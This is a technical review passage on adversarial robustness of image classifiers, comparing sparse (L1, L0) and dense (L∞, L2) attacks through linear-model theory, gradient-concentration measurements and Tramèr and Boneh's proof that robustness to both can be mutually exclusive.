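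*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) points out that an attacker with an L1 budget is also limited to the intersection of the L1 ball and the image range. An L1 ball of radius 12 contains a change of 12 to one colour value, but no colour value can change that much. The best attack on a linear score changes the values with the largest absolute weights first, moving each to the end of its range until the total change reaches the radius. Croce and Hein find that, at radius 12, this attack changes more than 24 values on average in an image with uniformly random colour values.

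That is as many values as eight pixels hold, although the values can be spread over more than eight pixels. This supports Zhong and Liu's explanation of why L1-trained networks are robust to sparse attacks. But an attack that changes twenty pixels as much as possible can still go well beyond the L1 budget.

Attacks that ignore the image range also waste some of the change they are allowed. Earlier L1 attacks projected a change onto the L1 ball and then clipped the resulting image to the valid range of 0 to 1. Suppose the ball has radius 1 and an attack proposes raising two pixel values, 0.9 and 0.5, by 1 and 0.5. Projection onto the ball reduces the increases to 0.75 and 0.25, and clipping then cuts the first to 0.1, for a total of 0.35. The nearest change that satisfies both limits raises the values by 0.1 and 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Croce and Hein found that projecting onto the intersection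 of the ball and the valid range almost always made the attacks stronger.

### Safety from both kinds of change

If a linear classifier is guaranteed safe in both an L1 ball and an L∞ ball, it is also safe in the convex hull of their union. Its decision boundary is flat, so if both balls lie on the correct side, every line segment between them does too.

Croce and Hein calculated how large an Lp ball fits inside this hull. If the two radii are ε₁ and ε∞, and neither ball contains the other, the smallest change outside the hull has size

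$$\min_{\delta \notin C}\|\delta\|_p = \frac{\varepsilon_1}{\left(\varepsilon_1/\varepsilon_\infty - \alpha + \alpha^q\right)^{1/q}}$$

Here C is the hull, α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L2, the radius is very close to √(ε₁ε∞) at commonly used values of ε₁ and ε∞. The usual CIFAR-10 values, ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, give an L2 radius of about 0.61, which exceeds the usual L2 budget of 0.5. A linear classifier that is safe at the standard L1 and L∞ radii is therefore also safe at the standard L2 radius.

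The guarantee is much smaller if the classifier is safe only in the two balls and not in the space between them. Another formula in the same paper gives a radius of about 0.22 for the largest L2 ball that fits inside their union. The hull's advantage over the union grows with the number of inputs, and with 3,072 inputs the guaranteed radius can be up to about 5.3 times as large.

In Claim 3, Tramèr and Boneh apply the same reasoning to an attacker who mixes dense and L1 changes, using a share β of one budget and 1 − β of the other. If the full dense attack would lower a linear score by 0.8 and the full L1 attack by 1.1, half of each lowers it by at most 0.95. A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of its parts, so the mixed attack is never stronger than the better pure one. The two results agree because every such mixture lies in the hull of the two balls. Tramèr and Boneh also show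 that the claim can fail for non-linear classifiers. In a simple data model, a classifier can resist both pure attacks at budgets where no classifier can resist the mixed one. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, mixing dense and L1 changes helped the attacker only slightly.

### What the shapes cannot settle

Neural networks are not linear, and a linear approximation can be poor for the large pixel changes in a sparse attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that when an attacker changes one colour pixel, the true change in the margin differs from the gradient's prediction by at most 1.5λ, where λ measures how fast the gradient can vary as that pixel changes. If each of the pixel's values moved by only 8/255, the bound would be about 1,000 times smaller. In the same paper's tests on nine adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and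 actual effects of adding a pixel partway through an attack was only 0.10 to 0.28. The 3.1% threshold is therefore a guide to what concentrated weights make possible, but it cannot predict the robust accuracy of a real network.

Even a method that represents the sparse set exactly can fail to prove robustness if it approximates the network. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested a small CIFAR-10 network on 100 images, of which it classified 70 correctly. An exact verifier proved that 61 of those 70 classifications stay correct under any change to any single pixel. A method that handled the L0 set exactly but approximated the network with linear bounds proved none of the 61.

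The formula for the hull has a similar limit. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. These networks are linear only within separate regions of the input space. Croce and Hein could apply their theorem only as far as the region around an image extends, so they trained networks to have wider regions. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L∞, they proved that one such network correctly classified 35.4% of 1,000 test images under every permitted change. For networks trained by other methods, the proven share was 2% or less. This training lowered the network's accuracy on unaltered images to 53%.

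Their experiments also show that a network can resist many attacks without a proof that it is safe from them. One network trained for provable L∞ robustness had a proof of safety on 52.0% of images for L∞ changes and on none for L1 changes, yet it still classified 48.1% of images correctly under L1 attacks. Ordinary L∞ adversarial training raised robust accuracy under L1 attacks from 39.0% to 60.4% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 39.5% to 36.0% on a dataset of German traffic signs. The shapes of the sets of allowed changes permit either outcome, and which one occurs depends on what the network has learned.

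Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether attackers need the corners of the L1 ball. They kept the L1 total fixed and capped the change to each colour value. On an undefended CIFAR-10 WideResNet-28-10, an L1 attack with a total of 4 succeeded on 96.9% of correctly classified images without a cap and 93.0% with a cap of 8/255. The capped changes also satisfy the usual L∞ limit, so an undefended network has many adversarial examples within both limits. The complete separation that Croce and Hein observed, at smaller radii, may therefore reflect which adversarial examples their attacks happened to find.

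On two L∞-trained XCiT-S12 networks, by contrast, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the same attack lost more than 5% of its successes under every cap that Shirian and colleagues tried, even one as loose as 64/255. This is what one would expect if L∞ training had removed many of the adversarial examples that spread small changes over many values but left those that rely on large changes to a few. But another L1 attack kept at least 95% of its successes with a cap of 64/255 on CIFAR-10 and only 4/255 on ImageNet. Its capped version also used a different projection, which makes the effect of the cap harder to isolate.

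## How L∞ training concentrates a model's sensitivity

A classifier can withstand dense changes whether it relies on many inputs or few. In a linear classifier, L∞ training favours relying on few, because a dense attacker can exploit every input with a non-zero weight. Training against L1-bounded attacks spreads the weights out instead. The input gradients of L∞-trained neural networks are similarly concentrated, but this explains only part of their vulnerability to sparse attacks.

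### What a non-zero weight costs

Take a linear classifier for two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, whose margin on an image is y(w·x + b). Since a dense attack can lower a linear score by up to ε‖w‖₁, the worst dense change leaves a margin of

$$y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

L∞ training adjusts the weights to keep this reduced margin high. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, Goodfellow and colleagues solved the attacker's problem exactly and obtained the training objective in closed form:

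$$\min_{w,b}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\zeta\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\big],\qquad \zeta(z)=\log(1+e^z)$$

This objective sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose input i has zero weight, and its weight then rises by a small amount t. The margin on each image changes by t·y·xᵢ, and a dense attack reduces it by a further tε. The margin under attack therefore increases on average only if the average of y·xᵢ exceeds ε. Since the bias b absorbs any offset that both classes share, the input's average values in the two classes must differ by more than 2ε, with low-margin images counting most in the averages. An attacker can erase any smaller difference by moving each class ε towards the other. At ε = 8/255, an input needs a difference of about 0.063 to receive any weight.

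A penalty on the squared weights has no such threshold. A tiny weight t adds only t² to the penalty, so almost every input that carries any information gets some weight.

The same thing happens in linear regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) found that L∞ training gives sparse solutions. As ε grows, the weights shrink to zero in almost the same way as in the lasso, the standard L1-penalized regression method. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under $\ell_\infty$-Perturbation* (2024) shows that if an input has no true effect, L∞ training can give it a weight of exactly zero, with a probability that does not approach zero as the number of training examples, n, grows. This holds when ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but not when it shrinks faster or slower.

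L∞ training still differs from an ordinary L1 penalty. An ordinary penalty adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss, whereas L∞ training subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, where its effect fades once the classifier is confident. If ε‖w‖₁ is 2, an image with a margin of 3 has a loss of about 0.31, which smaller weights would reduce noticeably. With a margin of 10, the loss is about 0.0003 and can hardly fall further. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left more than 5% error on the training set. Adversarial training also made the network's weights much more localised, so each unit responded to a smaller part of the image.

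### Why an L1 attacker spreads the weights out

An attacker with an L1 budget of r can lower the margin by at most r‖w‖∞, which depends only on the largest absolute weight. Smaller weights can grow to that size without helping the attacker, so training against this attack favors using every informative input, however weak, with equal absolute weights.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved a general version of this pairing between attacks and penalties. A support vector machine (SVM) is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, which is zero when the margin is at least 1 and otherwise equals 1 minus the margin. If an adversary can divide a total budget c among all the training examples, the worst-case attack raises the total hinge loss by exactly c‖w‖, where the norm of w is the dual of the norm that limits the changes.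 An L∞ budget therefore produces an L1 penalty, and an L1 budget produces an L∞ penalty.

The proof assumes that every linear classifier misclassifies at least one training example. The loss on that example is already positive, so the adversary can raise it by c‖w‖ by using the whole budget there. Dividing the budget among examples cannot raise the total loss by more, because an example that receives a share α of the budget gains at most αc‖w‖ in loss, and the shares add up to 1.

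In adversarial training, each image has its own budget of c, so the total across m training images could reach mc and the penalty could be up to m times as strong. But images with a large enough margin would add nothing to the penalty, so the exact equivalence no longer holds. Xu and colleagues' theorem establishes which norm corresponds to each attack, but not how strongly adversarial training will penalize that norm.

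Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) tested the pairing on spam and malicious PDF files in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*. They represented each email by which of 200 words it contained, and each PDF by how often each of 114 keywords occurred. The attacker could add or remove a limited number of words in a spam email, but could only add keywords to a PDF, since removing one may break the file. Demontis and colleagues trained SVMs with five different penalties on 250 legitimate and 250 malicious items, attacked the malicious items in a test set of the same size, and repeated the procedure five times.

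The SVM with the L∞ penalty, which evens out the weights, was the most secure against these sparse attacks, and its performance fell more slowly as the attacker changed more features. A mixture of L1 and L∞ penalties was reasonably secure and set many more weights to zero. In an example where an attacker tries to pass off a "9" as an "8", the L∞ penalty and the L1 and L∞ mixture held up better against a sparse attack, while the standard L2 penalty and a mixture of L1 and L2 held up better against a dense one.

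These results support the argument about sparse attacks more than the one about dense attacks. The dense attack had an L2 budget, which matches an L2 penalty, so the experiments never tested whether an L1 penalty is best against L∞ changes. The digit comparison is only one example. Demontis and colleagues also tuned each SVM with a score that rewarded evenly spread weights and zero weights as well as accuracy, so the penalties alone did not determine how the weights were spread. Tramèr and Boneh nevertheless credit this work and that of Xu and colleagues with showing the trade-off between dual norms in linear classifiers.

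### A hundred weak features or five strong ones

A small example shows both effects. An input has 100 features, each between −1 and 1, and positive values favour the correct class. Classifier A gives every feature a weight of 0.02, and every feature in its image is 0.5. Classifier B gives five features a weight of 0.2 and ignores the rest, and those five features are 1 in its image. Both classifiers have a margin of 1.

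| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights, ‖w‖₁ | 2 | 1 |
| Largest weight, ‖w‖∞ | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Change to every feature that brings the margin to zero | 0.5 | 1 |
| Features to move by 1 each to bring the margin to zero | 50 | 5 |
| Features to move all the way to −1 to make the margin negative | 34 | 3 |

B withstands dense changes twice as large as A does, but an attacker who moves features by 1 each needs to change only a tenth as many to fool B as to fool A. If the attacker can use the features' full range, fooling A takes 34 features and fooling B takes 3, because A's features can fall by 1.5 and B's by 2.

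The dense change needed to fool a classifier equals the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, which gives the weighted average of the feature values. This average is highest when all the weight is on the strongest features. The L1 change needed, ignoring the limits of the range, is the margin divided by the largest weight. If all the weights are equal, this is the sum of the feature values, which is 50 for A and 5 for B. Including another weak feature therefore increases the L1 change needed, even though it reduces the dense change needed by lowering the average.

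Concentration is useful against dense attacks only when features differ in strength. If all of A's features were at 1, its margin would be 2 and it would withstand dense changes of up to 1, just like B. An attacker who moves features by 1 each would then have to change all 100. L∞ training would not favour B, and a classifier could be robust to both dense and sparse attacks. The conflict between these two kinds of robustness is greatest in data with one strong feature and many weak ones, as in the simple model that Tramèr and Boneh analyse.

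### From weights to input gradients

Near a given image, a neural network's score changes roughly as a linear score would, with the input gradient at that image in place of the weights. If the argument for linear models carries over, L∞ training should reduce the L1 norm of the gradient and concentrate the remaining gradient on fewer inputs.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two classes. Their training objective has three parts:

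$$\min_\theta\;\hat{R}_n(f_\theta)+\varepsilon_n\widehat{\mathrm{TV}}_n(f_\theta)+\lambda_n R(\theta)$$

The first part is the average loss on n clean training examples. The second, a total variation term, measures how far an attacker with an L∞ budget of εₙ can push the network's output towards the wrong class, averaged over the examples and divided by εₙ. The third is weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights.

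The theorem describes what happens as the number of examples and the number of hidden units grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero at the same rate. Neither may shrink too fast. One permitted choice is n hidden units with ε and λ both equal to n^(−1/3). Lunk and colleagues prove that a subsequence of the best networks then converges to a function f with the lowest possible expected loss. If several functions tie for the lowest loss, the limit is one that minimises

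$$\int\|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

The integral is the average L1 norm of the input gradient over the data. The number α is the limit of λ/ε, and [f] is the smallest weight-decay penalty among all networks of this type that compute f, including infinitely wide ones. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, which includes the L1 penalty from the linear case.

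Lunk and colleagues illustrate the choice between tied functions with points on a plane. In a central square, each point is equally likely to have either label, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a jagged boundary in the square. Training with L∞ attacks produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to an axis, so the classifier depended on only one coordinate at a time. Training with L2 attacks produced a boundary that was smoother than after ordinary training and ran roughly along a diagonal, so both coordinates mattered.

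The theorem does not directly apply to the networks people train in practice. It covers one hidden layer and an attack budget ε that shrinks to zero, whereas CIFAR-10 networks have many layers and a fixed budget of 8/255. It also needs weight decay to shrink in step with ε, and its objective is a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for particular loss functions. For cross-entropy, the usual loss, the expected loss is strictly convex in the network's output and has at most one minimiser, so the limit cannot favour one minimiser over another. Any effect on practical networks must therefore come from the trade-off between loss and gradient size at a finite ε, which the theorem does not describe.

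Their measurements matter more for this reason. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with several L∞ budgets and five random seeds each, and also examined public ResNet-50s for ImageNet. They measured concentration with the Hoyer index, which for a gradient g with d entries is

$$\frac{\sqrt d-\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The index is 0 when all entries have the same size and 1 when only one entry is non-zero. Multiplying the gradient by a constant does not change the index, so it measures how concentrated the gradient is, regardless of how much the gradient has shrunk overall.

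On both datasets, L∞ training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and raised the Hoyer index, and larger budgets raised the index further. Even budgets small enough to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged clearly changed the gradients. L2 training on CIFAR-10 also lowered the L1 norm, but it did not raise the Hoyer index, which fell slightly at larger budgets. Weight decay alone barely changed the index. This is good evidence that the concentration comes from the L∞ budget rather than from adversarial training in general.

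But the effect can be modest. In a separate test, Lunk and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10. The Hoyer index was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after L∞ adversarial training, and 0.22 with their own objective. A gradient with 3,072 entries would score 0.12 if about 2,390 of them were equal and the rest were zero, and 0.20 if about 1,980 were equal. After L∞ training, this network's sensitivity was about as uneven as random numbers from a bell curve, which would score about 0.21.

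The index also limits how much of the gradient the largest entries can account for. At an index of 0.12, the 60 largest of 3,072 values can make up at most 9% of the L1 norm, and at 0.20 they can make up at most 12%. Lunk and colleagues point out that even in the ImageNet networks, very few entries are exactly zero and most are just very small.

### Does concentration explain the sparse failures?

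To a first approximation, a sparse attack lowers the margin by the sum of the k largest pixel contributions. This sum depends on the size of the whole gradient and the share of it in those pixels. L∞ training raises the share but reduces the size. Suppose it doubles the share of the top twenty pixels from 5% to 10%, while the gradient's L1 norm, relative to the margin, falls to an eighth of what it was. A dense attack then does an eighth of the damage it did before, and a sparse attack on the top twenty pixels does a quarter.

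In this example, L∞ training improves robustness to both attacks, but less so to the sparse one. The CIFAR-10 results show the same pattern, since attackers must change three to four times as many pixels to fool an L∞-trained network as an undefended one. Concentration can therefore explain why L∞ training improves robustness to sparse attacks much less than robustness to dense ones.

The gap can be large even without unusual concentration, though further concentration widens it. As the bell-curve example showed, a linear classifier that only just withstands dense changes can be fooled by a twenty-pixel attack even when its weights are no more uneven than random numbers.

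L2-trained networks lack the extra concentration, so they offer a partial test of whether it is the main cause of the weakness. If it is, they should resist sparse attacks better than L∞-trained networks. Zhong and Liu's results under sAA showed that they do not do so consistently at twenty pixels. The results are still mixed when the newer attack GRS is added. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the L2 version of one WideResNet keeps 6.2% robust accuracy against both attacks and the L∞ version keeps 2.6%, but a ResNet-18 keeps 3.9% with L2 training and 4.2% with L∞ training.

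This comparison is confounded because the training budgets differ in size as well as shape. A change that uses the full L∞ budget at every pixel has an L2 norm more than three times the L2 training radius, so L∞ training may shrink the whole gradient more, which would offset the harm from concentration. Separating the two effects would require the top pixels' contributions relative to the margin for each network, which neither the Hoyer index nor the L1 norm gives on its own.

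Another result from the same study fits the concentration account better. The GreedyPixel attack ranks pixels by their gradient on the clean image and changes them one at a time in that fixed order, so it should do best against networks whose sensitivity is concentrated in a few pixels that the gradient reveals. In both pairs of networks, the L∞-trained one was more vulnerable to this attack. With twenty pixels, the attack left the L∞-trained ResNet-18 with 50.5% robust accuracy and the L2-trained version with 58.4%. For the WideResNets, robust accuracy was 48.2% and 69.4%. The L∞-trained networks also kept a smaller share of the clean accuracy that Zhong and Liu report, about 60% compared with 65% for the ResNet-18s and 52% compared with 73% for the WideResNets.

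GreedyPixel is still a weak attack. On the four L∞-trained ResNets and WideResNets, it left about half of all images correctly classified, while sAA left 5% to 8%. Ranking pixels once, on the clean image, is evidently a poor way to find the most damaging set. This may be partly because GreedyPixel never revises its ranking, but the gradient is also a poor guide to the effect of large pixel changes.

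Measurements on ImageNet show how poorly the gradient predicts the effect of changing a pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* looked at L∞-trained networks partway through an attack and compared the predicted effect of adding each further pixel with the real one. In the ResNet convolutional networks, the predicted effects were far larger for a few pixels than for the rest, much as the concentration account would suggest. But in two of these networks, the top 0.1% of pixels were predicted to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, and they instead raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The score curves most sharply at the pixels where the gradient is largest, so a high derivative there may be a poor predictor of what happens when the pixel turns black or white.

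The Hoyer index describes only how a network responds to very small changes in its input. A network could have an evenly spread gradient and still react strongly to a large change in a single pixel. Lunk and colleagues tested their networks with L∞ and L2 attacks, so their results do not show whether networks with a higher index are easier to fool by changing a few pixels.

### When attacks spread out after training

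In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) found that attacks on adversarially trained networks change more pixels than attacks on ordinary ones. This appears to be evidence against the claim that L∞ training leaves classifiers vulnerable to sparse attacks. Duhme and colleagues tested nine networks, both convolutional and transformer-based, on four image datasets, using Lp budgets with p between 1 and 2. After adversarial training, attacks with p near 1 altered a large part of the image, and on transformers almost all of it. They concluded that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

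None of their networks was L∞-trained, however. Three quarters of each training batch consisted of adversarial examples, each using a value of p drawn at random between 1 and 2. The dual norms for this range run from L∞ at p = 1 to L2 at p = 2, and all of them penalise large individual gradient values more heavily than the L1 norm does. By the linear argument, this training should therefore spread sensitivity out, so that an attacker gains less from concentrating on a few pixels. The finding is what one would expect from the dual-norm account.

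The pixel counts are also an uncertain measure of sparse robustness. For each network, dataset and norm, Duhme and colleagues chose the attack size that cut accuracy to a third of its clean value, so more robust networks faced larger attacks. Once an L1 attack has pushed the most effective values to the end of their range, it can grow only by changing other pixels. A larger attack will therefore change more pixels even if the network's sensitivity is no more evenly spread.

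An L1 attack does not minimize the number of pixels it changes, and the count includes pixels it barely alters. Two attack algorithms with almost the same norm, p = 1 and p = 1.01, changed noticeably different numbers of pixels on the same networks, so the count partly depends on the algorithm. Even if one attack alters half the image, another might succeed with twenty pixels, and only a search with a fixed limit on the number of pixels can test for that.

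## When robustness to one kind of change rules out the other

L∞ training favours classifiers that rely on few inputs, which sparse attacks can exploit. Better training might avoid this, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that the data can make it impossible to resist both kinds of attack. In a simple data model, a classifier's accuracy under a small dense attack and its accuracy under an attack on one feature add up to at most 100%, a total that a classifier can reach by always giving the same answer.

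### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, introduced the data model to study why L∞ training lowers clean accuracy. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

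With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, the strong feature, x₀, matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.02 for one label and −0.02 for the other, so its sign matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200 or −200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time, more often than the strong feature does.

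A dense attack with ε = 2η = 0.04 can move the centre of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, or the reverse, so these features indicate the wrong label. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, against an attack of this size, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp₀/(1 − p₀). With p₀ = 0.95, a classifier that classifies 99% of clean examples correctly can classify at most 19% correctly under attack.

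They also show that, for α of at least 4 and p₀ of at most 0.975, a linear support vector machine given L∞ training on these data has accuracy p₀ both on clean examples and under any dense attack with ε below 1. This is the accuracy of x₀ alone. The training therefore protects against dense attacks, but an attacker can still defeat the classifier by changing one number.

### Why the two accuracies add up to 1

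The next table gives the size of two changes in the example with 10,000 weak features.

| Change | Features changed | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the strong feature | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shift every weak feature by 2η against the label | 10,000 | 400 | 4 | 0.04 |

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can shift the weak features but cannot reverse the strong one. With an L1 budget of 2, the attacker can do only the opposite. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 covers these two budgets, L∞ changes of up to 2η and L1 changes of up to 2. For every classifier f, the average of its error rates under the two attacks satisfies

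$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

A classifier that always answers +1 already achieves an average error of ½. Tramèr and Boneh call two budgets mutually exclusive perturbations when no classifier can have a lower average error across both than a trivial classifier like this one. (Their formula sets the threshold at one divided by the number of classes. This matches the trivial error rate only for two classes, since always giving the same answer is wrong 90% of the time with ten equally common ones.)

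For the proof, let G⁺ and G⁻ be the distributions of the strong feature x₀ for the labels +1 and −1, and let H⁺ and H⁻ be the corresponding distributions of the weak features. Clean positive examples come from (G⁺, H⁺) and clean negative ones from (G⁻, H⁻). The dense attack shifts the weak features, which turns positive examples into (G⁺, H⁻) and negative ones into (G⁻, H⁺). The sparse attack reverses x₀, which turns positive examples into (G⁻, H⁺) and negative ones into (G⁺, H⁻). Both attacks therefore produce the same two mixed distributions, but with opposite labels.

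Suppose the classifier answers +1 with probability a on (G⁺, H⁻) and with probability b on (G⁻, H⁺). Each label is equally common, so its accuracies are

$$\text{weak features shifted: } \tfrac12(a+1-b),\qquad \text{strong feature reversed: } \tfrac12(b+1-a)$$

These add up to exactly 1. The strongest attack within each budget lowers accuracy at least as much as the one in the proof, so the two robust accuracies add up to at most 1. The union robust accuracy cannot exceed the lower of the two, so it is at most 50%.

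The proof applies to classifiers of any complexity, trained on any amount of data. Both attacks require only the label and η, so they work without any knowledge of the classifier. The values of p₀, α and d affect only the size of the dense budget. Because reversing x₀ changes a single feature, the result also holds for an L0 budget of one feature.

### Four classifiers under attack

The next table shows the accuracy of four classifiers in the example under the two attacks from the proof. The third is the most accurate classifier possible on clean data. It outputs the sign of 2.94x₀ + 0.04(x₁ + … + x_d), which weights each feature by the evidence it provides.

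| Classifier | Clean | Weak features shifted | Strong feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature only | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| Best on clean data | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% |
| Always answers +1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The classifier that is most accurate on clean data relies mainly on the weak features, so the dense attack harms it far more than the sparse attack does. Giving x₀ more weight would raise its accuracy under the dense attack and lower its accuracy under the sparse attack by the same amount.

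An attacker can do more damage than the proof requires. The 5.0% in the first row consists of examples in which x₀ was already wrong, so reversing it corrects the answer. An attacker who leaves those examples alone reduces the accuracy to zero. The sum of the weak features still withstands an L1 budget of 2, which can lower a typical total of 200 only to 198, but it fails against an L0 attack that can set one weak feature to any number, such as minus one million.

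### Conditions that images may not meet

The model has only one strong feature, so a sparse attacker can reverse all the strong evidence at once. If there were instead 100 strong features, each matching the label 95% of the time independently of the others, a majority vote among them would almost never be wrong. No dense attack with ε below 1 could change a single vote, and an attacker who reversed twenty correct votes would still leave about 75 of the 100 correct, so the same classifier would resist both dense and sparse attacks. An object in a photograph usually covers many pixels, so images may have more strong evidence than twenty pixels can reverse.

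The result also depends on the weak features having means so close to zero that a single small shift reverses all of them. The dense budget in the theorem is just large enough to do this. With a quarter of that budget, ε = 0.01, the attacker can only halve the means. The sum of the weak features then still predicts the right class 84.1% of the time, and an L1 attack with a budget of 2 barely changes it.

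There is some evidence that real data contain weak features like these. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while L∞ training gave such pixels none. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier. Adding the weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. These results support the model's account of dense attacks, but they do not show that a few pixels hold all the strong evidence.

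Tramèr and Boneh caution that these distributions are much simpler than real data, and that adversarial examples may not be inevitable in practice. They suggest that current networks are vulnerable because the networks learn superficial statistics that share some properties with these distributions.

The CIFAR-10 budgets they tested don't meet the strict definition. Their L∞-trained network kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, so even if a stronger L1 attack reduced its L1 accuracy to zero, its average would be about 35%, compared with 10% for a trivial classifier. Later work sometimes uses the term more loosely. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), for example, uses it for attacks where improving robustness to one inevitably reduces robustness to the other. Two budgets could meet that condition even if a classifier did well against both.

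### When a non-linear classifier can resist both

In an appendix, Tramèr and Boneh change the budgets and find a classifier with some robustness to both. They keep α = 2, set p₀ to about 0.977, lower the L∞ budget from 2η to 1.5η, and raise the L1 budget from 2 to 3. The classifier is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{sign}\Big(3\,\mathrm{sign}(x_0)+\frac{2}{\sqrt d}\sum_{i=1}^d x_i\Big)$$

The classifier uses only the sign of x₀, so the strong feature contributes 3 or −3 however far an attacker moves it. Let W be the weak features' contribution in favour of the correct label, with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose x₀ favours the correct label. The dense attack lowers W by 6 but cannot reverse x₀, so the answer stays correct if 3 + W − 6 > 0, or W > 3. The L1 attack reverses x₀, which then contributes −3, and has little left for the weak features, so the answer stays correct if W is above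 a threshold slightly higher than 3.

The two attacks therefore fail on almost the same examples. With d = 10,000, about 67% of examples survive both, compared with 50% for a trivial classifier. (Tramèr and Boneh give a union error of at most 35% for any d of at least 200. Their proof has the attacker spend 2 on reversing x₀, but slightly more than 1 is enough to change its sign. If the attacker spends the rest on weak features, this classifier needs a d of about 750 to meet the bound.)

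No linear classifier can do this. An attacker who combines two thirds of the dense budget with one third of the L1 budget can move x₀ and the centre of every weak feature to zero. The features then contain no information about the label, so every classifier is wrong at least half the time. Against a linear classifier, combining the budgets works no better than the stronger of the two attacks alone, so its union error must also be at least 50%. The non-linear classifier can avoid this bound because the damage from changing x₀ is not proportional to the size of the change.

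Capping the weak features as well would extend this robustness to an L0 attack on one feature. If the classifier capped them at ±4, changing one weak feature could move the total by at most 0.16 when d = 10,000. The attacker's best option would be to reverse x₀, and about two thirds of examples would still be classified correctly under both attacks.

### Two concentric spheres

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) gave an earlier proof that robustness in L∞ and robustness in L2 can conflict. Their two classes lie on concentric spheres, one of radius r₁ and the other of larger radius r₂. They measure a decision boundary's robustness by its smallest distance from either class, and consider the boundary whose points are equally far from both. In L2, this boundary is the sphere halfway between the two.

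In L∞, the boundary has a different shape. To find its position above the "north pole" of the inner sphere, they place a cube so that one face touches the pole and the opposite corners touch the outer sphere. The centre of the cube lies on the boundary, at a distance Δ from the pole:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sqrt{r_1^2+3r_2^2+d\,(r_2^2-r_1^2)}-2r_1}{d+3}$$

Δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. With radii of 1 and 1.3 and 3,072 dimensions, Δ is 0.014, whereas the halfway sphere is 0.15 from both classes. An attacker who starts at the pole can therefore cross the L∞ boundary by altering one coordinate, with about a tenth of the L2 change needed to reach the halfway sphere. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on such spheres for L∞ robustness, they did become less robust in L2 as the dimension grew.

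They conclude that, in general, no single boundary can be the most robust in every norm. By their measure, however, the halfway sphere is the most robust in both norms here. Along a diagonal, where all coordinates are equal, the two classes are only 0.3/√3,072, or 0.0054, apart in L∞, so no boundary can guarantee a distance of more than half that, 0.0027, from both classes. The halfway sphere guarantees this distance because moving an L2 distance of 0.15 changes at least one coordinate by 0.15/√3,072 or more. Some points, such as the poles, are farther from the L∞ boundary than from the halfway sphere, but the L∞ boundary's smallest distance is no larger.

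The example is therefore weaker evidence than Tramèr and Boneh's theorem that the conflict is unavoidable. It shows that a boundary chosen for L∞ can have poor L2 robustness even when another boundary offers the same L∞ guarantee without that weakness. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also use it to argue against describing Mądry and colleagues' L∞-trained digit classifier as overfitted to L∞. In their view, the classifier learned exactly the kind of boundary it was trained to learn.

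### Discarding extreme values

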